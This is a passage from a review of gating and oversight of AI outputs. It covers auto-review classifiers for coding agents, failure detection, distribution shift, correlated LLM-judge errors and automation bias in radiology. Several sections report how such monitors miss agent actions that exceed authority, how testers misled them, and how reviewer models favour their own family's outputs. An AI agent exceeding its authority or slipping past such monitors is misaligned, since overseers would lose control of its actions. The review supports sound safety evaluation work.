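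Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that most individual and team users would get automated review by default. In the company's own experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases, and Anthropic then made changes that cut the miss rate on those cases from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

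A harder test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an experiment with 128 scenarios in which an agent managed computer systems. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority (115 of 142) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some were missed because they never reached the classifier, but even among the types of action it checks, it missed 70%. The scenarios deliberately varied how much an action could affect, so these rates don't apply to everyday use. They do suggest that a miss rate measured on one set of cases is a poor guide to the rate on another.

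OpenAI released a similar reviewer for its own coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a restricted area of the computer and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

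In tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, and rejected 90.3% of artificial ones in which the agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues say that users sometimes approve commands they don't understand, so the reviewer may have been right to reject some of the remaining 0.9% of real requests. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer, and warn that it cannot detect harmful actions inside the restricted area.

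### Detailed records and false alarms

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used five language models to test the common worry that a reviewer will accept bad work if it comes with an impressive account of careful checking, and found a different problem.

Each model reviewed restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. The model received the candidate restaurants, excerpts from customer reviews and a recommendation, which was either correct or failed to meet exactly one of the user's requirements. When the recommendation was wrong, one of the excerpts always showed the error.

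The researchers varied the record of work that came with the recommendation. Some recommendations had no record, some had a four-step summary, and some had a check of each requirement. The most elaborate record added a claim that a particular requirement had been rechecked. That claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. In half the cases, labels showed which restaurant each excerpt described. Three runs of every combination gave 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

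The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, whatever the record contained. But some rejected correct recommendations far more often when the record was elaborate. The table shows these false alarms for the three most affected models.

| Model | No record, no labels | Elaborate record, no labels | No record, labels | Elaborate record, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
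| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, about 60% of the false alarms included the explanation that it was unclear which restaurant an excerpt described. This explanation disappeared with labels, but false alarms still increased as the record became more detailed. The models often rejected a correct recommendation because no excerpt confirmed one of the requirements. Without labels, the false alarm rates of two Claude Opus models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and these increases could be due to chance.

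Chen and colleagues separated two possible causes using signal detection theory. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed work from sound work, and the criterion, *c*, measures how readily it rejects:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(share of errors caught) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A more negative *c* means a greater tendency to reject. Across all five models without labels, accuracy fell from 80% with no record to 70% with the most elaborate record. Sensitivity changed little, from 2.4 to 2.7, while the criterion *c* moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The models could still tell good recommendations from bad ones, but they had become too strict. An engineer who looked only at accuracy might buy a more capable model when the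 existing one needed a different threshold.

The right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. In 1,000 cases, half of them flawed, moving from no record to a detailed one would prevent about seven misses and add 105 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Confidence scores would not always help identify the false alarms. Qwen's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

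This is a problem for the sceptics' proposal, because an overly strict reviewer sends correct work back to the people it was supposed to relieve. Hiding the record from the reviewer, as Anthropic does, may avoid this problem. The study covers only restaurant recommendations with visible evidence, so it does not show whether an elaborate record could help conceal a less obvious error.

### The defence of human review

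Defenders of human review accept much of the evidence against it but blame how organisations set it up. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. To be effective, reviewers need training, time, an understanding of the system and the power to change what it does, all of which are missing for a caseworker with two minutes per claim and no access to the evidence.

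Gaube and colleagues also argue against choosing between individual reviewers and institutional monitoring. They describe at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, developers watch for declining accuracy over many patients and retrain the model, and a compliance officer can order retraining if the system breaks the rules. Green's criticism applies most strongly where individual review is the only layer.

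Better records could make both human and automated review easier to audit. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, argues that a decision should come with a statement of what would have changed it. "Recycle, because the base is cracked; resell if it were intact" gives an auditor something to check that "I carefully examined the item" does not. Lumbroso supports this with examples from his own projects rather than a controlled test.

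Anthropic's own data partly support the defenders of human review. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval. They probably rejected some of those plans because they had changed their minds, rather than because the plans contained errors. Even so, people who approve commands almost automatically seem willing to examine proposals that come up less often and whose effects they can understand.

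## Which errors pass the gate unnoticed

A human reviewer can correct only the errors that a gate flags. Gating on confidence and gating on an independent check both miss some errors, and people disagree about which misses fewer. The answer depends on the kind of error, because a score that is good at ranking ordinary mistakes as risky can still rank other mistakes among the safest answers.

### Benchmarks of failure detection

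In 2022, two research groups compared many scores, and neither found one that reliably beat plain confidence. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six collections of medical images, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and retina photographs. Besides confidence and the trust score, the nine included the average confidence of several networks and a second network's estimate of how much probability the first gave to the right answer. The scores were generally much better than chance, but none beat confidence on all the collections. Even with a threshold that flagged 20% of the right answers, many errors got through in most collections.

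The trust score did well on some collections but badly on two, the kidney-cell images and the X-rays with possible signs of pneumonia. In plots of the networks' inner values, the categories overlapped more in these two than in the others. This overlap probably explains the poor results. Where categories overlap, a case lies about as far from the predicted category as from the nearest other one, so the trust score stays near 1 whether the prediction is right or wrong.

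*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) added tests in which the data changed after training. Confidence was again the best score or close to it, whether it came from one run of the network or an average over many runs with random parts switched off. Scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs sometimes did better, but only on images of things outside all the model's categories.

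They also found that rounding lets some errors through. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a very confident network can give thousands of images a confidence of exactly 1, and the gate can no longer rank them. For one network on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of confidence was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. Calculating the confidence at higher precision can avoid this loss.

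More recent tests of image classifiers mostly agree with the 2022 results, as long as the test data resemble the training data. In Gogulapati's test, a confidence-based score accepted 84.8% of the test photographs under a 5% risk limit, while a score that also used distance accepted 80.6%. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a score based on whether an answer stays the same after six mild changes to the photograph, such as a slight rotation or blur. For one type of network, this score's AUROC was 0.057 lower than confidence's, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

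Kalita and Singh also explain why the extra runs add so little. A network gives each category a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. They prove that a change to the photograph can alter the answer only if

gap between the two highest logits ≤ √2 × distance the change moves the logits.

The original output already contains the gap, so the extra runs can help only if wrong answers move further than right ones with the same gap. Among images with similar gaps, wrong answers barely moved further, and the distance predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance.

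Scores trained to detect failures can do better on other tasks. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* tested a deployed model that outlines the liver in scans. Trained detectors did best on its data, which came from 73 sites in eight countries. Outlining differs from classification because the model gives a confidence for every point in the scan, and engineers have to combine these into one score.

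Language models have a similar problem, and *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to turn token probabilities into a score for a gate. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports that for one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, the probability of the whole answer had an AUROC of only 0.62 in one test. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other answers from the same model, reached 0.80. There is therefore less reason to use confidence as the default score for language models than for image classifiers.

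*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that adding a correctness probe, a small classifier that predicts whether an answer is right, generally improved on scores that measure only the model's uncertainty. It also warns that a high AUROC does not make a gate safe at strict thresholds. Suppose a model gets 900 answers right and 100 wrong. If 10 wrong answers score above all the right ones and the other 90 score below them, the AUROC is 0.90. But the gate will accept those 10 errors before it accepts any right answer. Its lowest possible selective risk is therefore 10 in 910, or 1.1%, so no threshold meets a limit of 1%.

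### Confident errors under distribution shift

*Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of error that a gate should catch. The model can be wrong about a familiar kind of input, an unfamiliar version of a known category, or something that belongs to none of its categories. At the warehouse, these might be an ordinary kettle, a kettle photographed under new lights, and a leaking battery that needs hazardous-waste disposal. A detector of unusual inputs might flag the battery but would miss the error on the ordinary kettle. It would also flag unusual items that the model had classified correctly.

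A shift also removes the guarantee behind a threshold. In an earlier example, the gate accepted 800 of 1,000 items with 30 errors, and the upper bound on selective risk was just under 6%. Suppose the company opens a second site that adds 200 items a week, and glare in that site's photographs hides cracks. If the gate accepts 150 of these items and 45 of them are wrong, selective risk rises to 75 in 950, or 7.9%. Coverage falls only from 80% to 79%, so the gate's records show almost no change.

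Jaeger and colleagues measured the harm from such shifts by averaging selective risk, where lower is better, over all levels of coverage. When the data changed, one network's average with plain confidence rose from 0.010 to 0.143 on tissue images, but only from 0.062 to 0.070 on photographs from wildlife cameras. These increases include the model's loss of accuracy as well as any loss in the quality of the confidence ranking. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) notes that researchers have studied this loss of accuracy between hospitals more than the effect on confidence.

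Confidence can miss these errors because it reduces the network's whole computation to one number. With two categories, the probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. Logits of 3 and 1 give a confidence of 0.88, and so do logits of 30 and 28, even if no training image produced logits that high. Shin and Kim (2026) make the same point in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* about a network that represents each image with 768 internal values. For any image, small changes in 767 of the 768 independent directions leave the confidence almost unchanged.

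Shin and Kim found that most checks on the inner values largely repeat what confidence already measures, even though such checks should be able to use this lost information. For example, comparing an image with its predicted category, rather than with all the training images, raised the AUROC of a distance score by 5.6 percentage points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with confidence.

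Their own score, CANARY, removes the overlapping part first.

1. Take the inner values of training images that the network classified correctly, and find the 512 directions in which they vary most. Remove these directions and keep what is left, called the residual.
2. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th-nearest residual in the predicted category.
3. Convert the distance and the confidence into percentiles among correctly classified images, so that a low value means an unusual case.
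4. Combine the two percentiles using a weight *w* chosen on unshifted data:

score = *w* ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − *w*) ln(distance percentile)

CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift, and the three losses were tiny. The gains were largest on natural shifts, such as drawings of familiar objects, and for networks whose confidence was unreliable to begin with. Some gains were very small, such as AUROC increases of 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of the same network.

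Kalita and Singh's consistency score also became more useful when something had misled the network. It outperformed the gap between logits on images with added noise, but this gain did not extend to unfamiliar kinds of shift. The score had an AUROC of 0.83 for distinguishing original images from those deliberately altered to fool the network. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.37, which means it tended to be higher for the altered images.

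Consistency checks miss wrong answers that are stable. Kalita and Singh found many such errors on retina scans, partly because some categories were more common in the test data than in the training data. A network that has learned that a disease is rare will keep underestimating it after an outbreak, however often someone rotates the scan. Correcting for the new frequencies closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

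The evidence on shift supports using an independent check alongside confidence. It also counts against exempting answers with a confidence above 0.95, as the four-agent system does.

### Lower accuracy for some groups

Raising a threshold can make the accepted answers more accurate on average but less accurate for some groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that had learned a misleading shortcut. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on a chest X-ray. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who most need a diagnosis because they may not have been treated yet.

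To explain the effect, Jones and colleagues put right and wrong answers on one scale. They convert a confidence *p* to ½ ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 when *p* is 0.50 and about 1 when *p* is 0.88, and make the value negative if the answer is wrong. A gate with a threshold of 1 removes the answers between −1 and 1 and keeps the right answers above 1 and the wrong answers below −1.

Suppose one in ten items at the warehouse is refurbished, with a new casing that hides old faults. The values for each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 1 for ordinary items and −0.25 for refurbished ones.

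| Items | Accuracy without a gate | Accuracy of accepted answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Refurbished | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| All | 80% | 91% | 50% |

The gate raises average accuracy by 11 points but lowers accuracy for refurbished items. More than half of that group's bell curve lies below zero, so the gate removes 74% of the group's right answers but only 62% of its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves including the bell curve, raising the threshold improves a group's accuracy if it is above 50% without a gate and lowers it if it is below 50%.

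They tested five image and text datasets. On photographs of faces, where a model identifying hair colour could use gender as a shortcut, accuracy for the worst group fell as the threshold rose. On birds, chest X-rays and online comments, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy improved for every group, but unequally. When the gate accepted only half the cases, it rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

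Jones and colleagues also compared each gate with a hypothetical gate that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them randomly over the groups. The real gates did worse for the worst-performing group. Results were similar with a confidence score based on many runs of the model, each with random parts of it switched off.

More recent work confirms the problem but offers no score that solves it everywhere. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested three vision-language models on photographs of land and water birds, some with mismatched backgrounds. When the gate used the gap between the two highest logits to accept about 80% of the photographs, one model's error rate for the worst group was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% in the random comparison.

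They then used the highest logit alone as the score. The gap between overall coverage and coverage for the least-accepted group shrank from 13 to 22 percentage points to 4 to 6 points, but the overall error rate rose by about 2 points. On a second dataset, with everyday objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points. For one of the models, adding random noise to the original score would have worked at least as well.

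Another option is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps every group's error rate within a limit, but groups with more errors get fewer automatic answers. If review is slow, people in those groups wait longer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so referrals can add to existing disadvantages.

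A gate can refer different groups at similar rates. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested a gate for models that predict students' answers. With a target referral rate of 20%, the gate referred between 19% and 22% of cases for each recorded gender. However, the rate increased with age, from 15–18% for younger year groups to 22–29% for older ones. These figures don't measure how accurate the accepted predictions are.

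The best remedy in Jones and colleagues' tests was to train the model to reduce its error on whichever group was doing worst. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for every group. This supports repairing models as well as filtering their outputs. But the method requires knowing each training example's group, and a gate that accepts confident errors supplies few of the labels this training needs. In the warehouse example, refurbished items make up less than 7% of accepted items, so an audit sample of 200 would contain about 13 of them. The company would have to sample refurbished items more heavily to measure their error rate.

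### Shifts too small to trigger an alarm

Every alarm needs some tolerance, because ordinary data vary and an alarm that responded to every fluctuation would be useless. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, calculate how large an error such a tolerance can hide. Their monitor checks predictions of how many operating cycles a machine has left. A machine's remaining life should not rise, so the monitor carries its recent accepted predictions forward and sounds an alarm if a new one is too far from the expected value. A disturbance goes undetected if

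change in the prediction ≤ slack + threshold.

The slack is how far an error can move the prediction before it reaches the expected value. Suppose recent predictions imply that a machine has 75 cycles left, and the correct new prediction is 72. The slack for an upward error is 3 cycles. With a threshold of 18 cycles, a faulty sensor could add 21 cycles to the prediction, and the monitor would accept the resulting 93.

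A lower threshold would catch smaller errors but cause more false alarms. On one set of simulated engine data, lowering the threshold from 18.2 to 10.8 cycles raised the share of normal readings sent to a person from 3.0% to 16.5%. Arunkumar and colleagues estimate that this would increase the cost of false alarms from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

The monitor can also miss slow drift. Each small change passes and becomes part of the history used to check the next prediction, so the expected value gradually moves too. A lower threshold slows this but cannot prevent it. To catch the drift, the monitor would need a reference that the drift cannot affect, such as a regular physical inspection.

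Monitors that compare batches of data have the same weakness. If 2% of the warehouse's items come from a new supplier and the rest stay the same, the true Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the old and new data cannot exceed 0.02. An alarm set at 0.05 would therefore go off only by chance, even if the model were wrong about every new item.

*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on monitoring chest X-ray models, points out that a model's output probabilities can stay almost the same during changes that later cause failures in some groups of patients. A network's inner values can also change without affecting its answers. Neither a confidence gate nor a distance check can rule out harmful shifts below its threshold. Large enough random samples with labels can rule them out, which favours the sceptics' proposal to audit the whole system.

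### Errors shared by the model and its checker

A checker can be accurate overall and still miss most of the errors it is supposed to catch. For example, a model and a second model that checks it might each misclassify 50 of 1,000 items. If they give the same wrong answer to 30 of those items, comparing their answers catches only 20 of the first model's 50 errors, although the checker is right 95% of the time.

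Language models often share errors in this way. If two models both get a four-option question wrong, and each picks a wrong answer independently at random, they will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found much higher rates for some pairs. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. The rate was 99.9% for a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so replacing a checker with a more accurate model may not make it more independent.

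A majority vote of many models is not necessarily more accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose that model's answer. Including weaker models may also have lowered the vote's accuracy, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference.

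A language model may also rate outputs from its own family too highly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs, and that GPT and Claude models favoured outputs from others in their families. Llama and Mistral models showed no family bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text and found self-preference in all of them, although it was relatively low in GPT-4o. Nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models suggested a preference for the family.

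These results need careful interpretation, because a model might rate its family's outputs highly when they really are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that simple comparisons can confuse this with bias. Still, the risk of bias applies to automated reviewers such as Anthropic's, which belongs to the same family as the coding agents it checks.

A checker can also inherit errors from the tools it uses. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in 916 pairs of program functions, each made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. Some models also received notes from a conventional program analyser. The researchers falsified some notes by listing a missing safety check as present, and others by listing an existing check as missing.

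The false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. The false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. In a gate, a wrong "safe" from one component can therefore make the next one less likely to look for flaws.

Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. Liu and Gao had more success when they verified each note in a separate step and then showed the model which notes were false. When the notes contained false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points on 300 new pairs. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been due to chance.

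These findings weaken the case for using a second language model as an independent check. They apply less to checks that use different evidence, such as the camera and lidar comparison or the Simplex controller's direct measurements. They also count against replacing people with automated reviewers from the same family as the system under review, although people who read the tool's assurances first could make the same mistake.

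### A fair comparison of gates

To choose between the views, researchers would need to run several gates on the same deployed model and cases, with each gate referring the same number of cases. At the warehouse, each gate might refer 200 items in every 1,000. The gates could use confidence alone, a distance score alone, both, or a second model from a different family. Annotators would label a random sample of all the items without knowing the model's answer or which gates had flagged them. The best gate would leave the fewest errors among the 800 accepted items, both overall and in each group. The researchers would then repeat the count after a real change in the data, without adjusting any threshold.

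Such a comparison requires many labels because accepted errors are rare. With a selective risk of 3.75%, annotators would have to label about 2,700 accepted items to find 100 errors, and several times as many to study a group that makes up a tenth of the items. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* describes finding failures by hand as impractical at scale, especially when the model rarely fails, and warns that engineers may have to repeat the search whenever they update the model.

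## Whether reviewers correct the errors they are shown

In the warehouse's week of 1,000 items, the gate flagged 70 wrong answers and the reviewers corrected all of them, but real reviewers sometimes confirm a wrong answer or overturn a right one. Bainbridge and Green expected reviewers to do badly, and several experiments with deliberately wrong advice support them. In large breast screening studies, however, radiologists detected more cancers when they worked with AI.

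### Doctors and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues asked 48 people to classify heart sounds with help from an AI that gradually stopped working. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors in training and 11 were experienced doctors. Each person heard 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, saw a visual trace of each sound, and answered "normal" or "abnormal".

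The researchers told the reviewers that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They had actually chosen its answers so that nine in ten were right in the first block, six in ten in the second, five in ten in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with the trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's. Researchers often propose this second procedure, called cognitive forcing, to reduce automation bias. They hope that people who have already formed a view will weigh the advice against it, instead of starting from the advice and looking for reasons to agree.

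Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block all the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so 58% is also the share of the AI's errors that participants rejected, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

Deciding first did not help. In the last block, people who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, this gap may be due to chance. In the group that decided first, the accuracy of the answers people gave before seeing the AI's did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so they were giving up right answers after they saw the AI's wrong ones.

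Deferring to the AI was reasonable given what the researchers had told the doctors. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent, the odds that the AI is right are 0.96 × 0.20 to 0.04 × 0.80, or six to one. The doctors' mistake was to keep relying on the 96% figure after it had stopped being true. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the doctors doubted themselves instead of the AI.

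Only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or no worse than the person alone. In the first block, participants scored 81% while the AI scored 90%, so human involvement made the results worse. In the other three blocks, participants did better than the AI but worse than unassisted people, so no block met both standards.

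The experiment compressed a complete breakdown into 40 cases, always shown in the same order. Most participants were still in training, although experience made no measurable difference. Participants had no patient to examine and no other test results. The mismatched traces also make it hard to tell which part of the malfunction caused the result in the last block. Real failures may be subtler, and busy doctors may be less attentive.

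### Effort and attitude

Annotators who correct a model's suggested labels face a similar task. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers in the United States checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers wrote these suggestions themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on such tables. Each worker checked ten suggestions, and the analysis covers the last seven, four of which were wrong.

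The researchers randomly varied three things:

- whether a worker who marked a suggestion as wrong also had to enter the right value
- whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task

Workers who had to enter the right value marked fewer suggestions as wrong than workers who did not. They missed more errors but overturned fewer right suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but it did not differ in a statistical model that allowed for workers' characteristics. The extra effort therefore seems to have made people demand stronger evidence before they objected, without making them worse at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones. Missing more errors is still a problem when a missed error does more harm than a needless correction. Beck and colleagues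 suggest that one group of annotators could judge the suggestions and another could supply the corrections, so that annotators who object have no extra work to do.

The bonus had no clear effect, and neither did the first three suggestions. The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a seemingly unrelated survey about AI a week earlier. Those with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, though they also overturned more correct suggestions. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this result. Workers who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, which suggests that an ordinary pool of annotators may lean towards accepting suggestions.

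How often workers caught an error depended heavily on what they needed to know to spot it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. For one company, the suggestion was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it. The bonus may have had no effect because it could not give workers the knowledge they lacked.

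The average accuracy of 66% to 68% is only 9 to 11 points above the 57% that a worker would have scored by rejecting every suggestion. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether the suggestions helped or harmed overall.

### Radiologists and planted errors

The best-known experiment of this kind is a few years old. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade breast X-rays on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of scans that the radiologists graded correctly:

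| Radiologists | AI's suggestion right | AI's suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every scan came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how well the same radiologists would have graded the 12 scans without one. Those scans may have been harder, which would explain some of the gap, but the gap is so large, and so much larger for beginners, that the suggestions probably caused much of it.

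In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% without the AI to 23% with it. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. These percentages come from only 30 readings per group.

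The other experiment tested what happens when an AI overlooks a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report, the share of cancers that the median reader detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so the AI's advice affected where they looked, not just how they judged what they saw.

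Dratsch has proposed several remedies, according to RSNA, a society of radiologists. The AI could show the probability of each output, users could learn how the system reasons, and organisations could make users feel accountable for their decisions. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy, so general knowledge about AI may not be enough.

### The Swedish screening trial

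The best evidence in favour of human review with AI comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored below 10, and two read those that scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

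Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. For scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to display these marks only after reading the scan themselves. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trial's designers showed the score early because they hoped to create a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is likely.

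| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |

The third row is calculated from the first two. With AI, a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 means screening missed about 82 cancers, and 338 ÷ (338 + 82) is 80.5%. Without AI, screening missed about 93. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer missed ones, and the difference in missed cancers may be due to chance. If some of the additional cancers would never have caused symptoms, the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% overstates the benefit. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely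 to be harmless, but the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

Radiologists overrode most of the software's extra-high-risk alarms. The software gave this label to about 1% of scans, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues had earlier analysed the first 80,033 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. In that analysis, radiologists recalled 189 of 490 women with extra-high-risk scans, and 136 of the 189 had cancer.

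The trial provides much less evidence about whether radiologists catch cancers that the software misses. In the earlier analysis, radiologists found 244 cancers in the whole AI group, only six of them among the 30,464 scans with scores of 1 to 7. If the low scores had made them careless enough to overlook another six, the total without that carelessness would have been 250. A strong automation bias on the cancers the software misses could therefore have little effect on the trial's overall result.

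One clinic read all the scans, using one type of X-ray machine and one AI system, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues warned that good results could lead to over-reliance later. The increase in detected cancers was 20% in the earlier analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had got used to the software and perhaps come to trust it more, because they learned which of the women they called back had cancer.

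### When the checker corrects the person

Usually, a model produces its output first and a person then checks it for mistakes. The German PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), tested a tool that reverses this order. The study covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI.

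The viewer had two tools. The first tagged scans as normal when the software rated them very unlikely to show cancer, and radiologists could see this tag in their list before opening a scan. The second, called the safety net, was for very suspicious scans. It showed nothing while the radiologist was reading. If the radiologist then judged such a scan unsuspicious, a warning appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to keep or change the decision.

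The safety net is a gate on the radiologist's answers. It accepts most of them silently and flags the few that conflict with a strong signal from the software. The software doesn't influence the radiologist's first reading, except that the radiologist can see the case was not tagged as normal. A radiologist who has overlooked something also gets a specific place to look, which is easier to check than the label "abnormal" alone.

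| Result | Scans tagged normal | Scans with a safety-net warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 2,233 |
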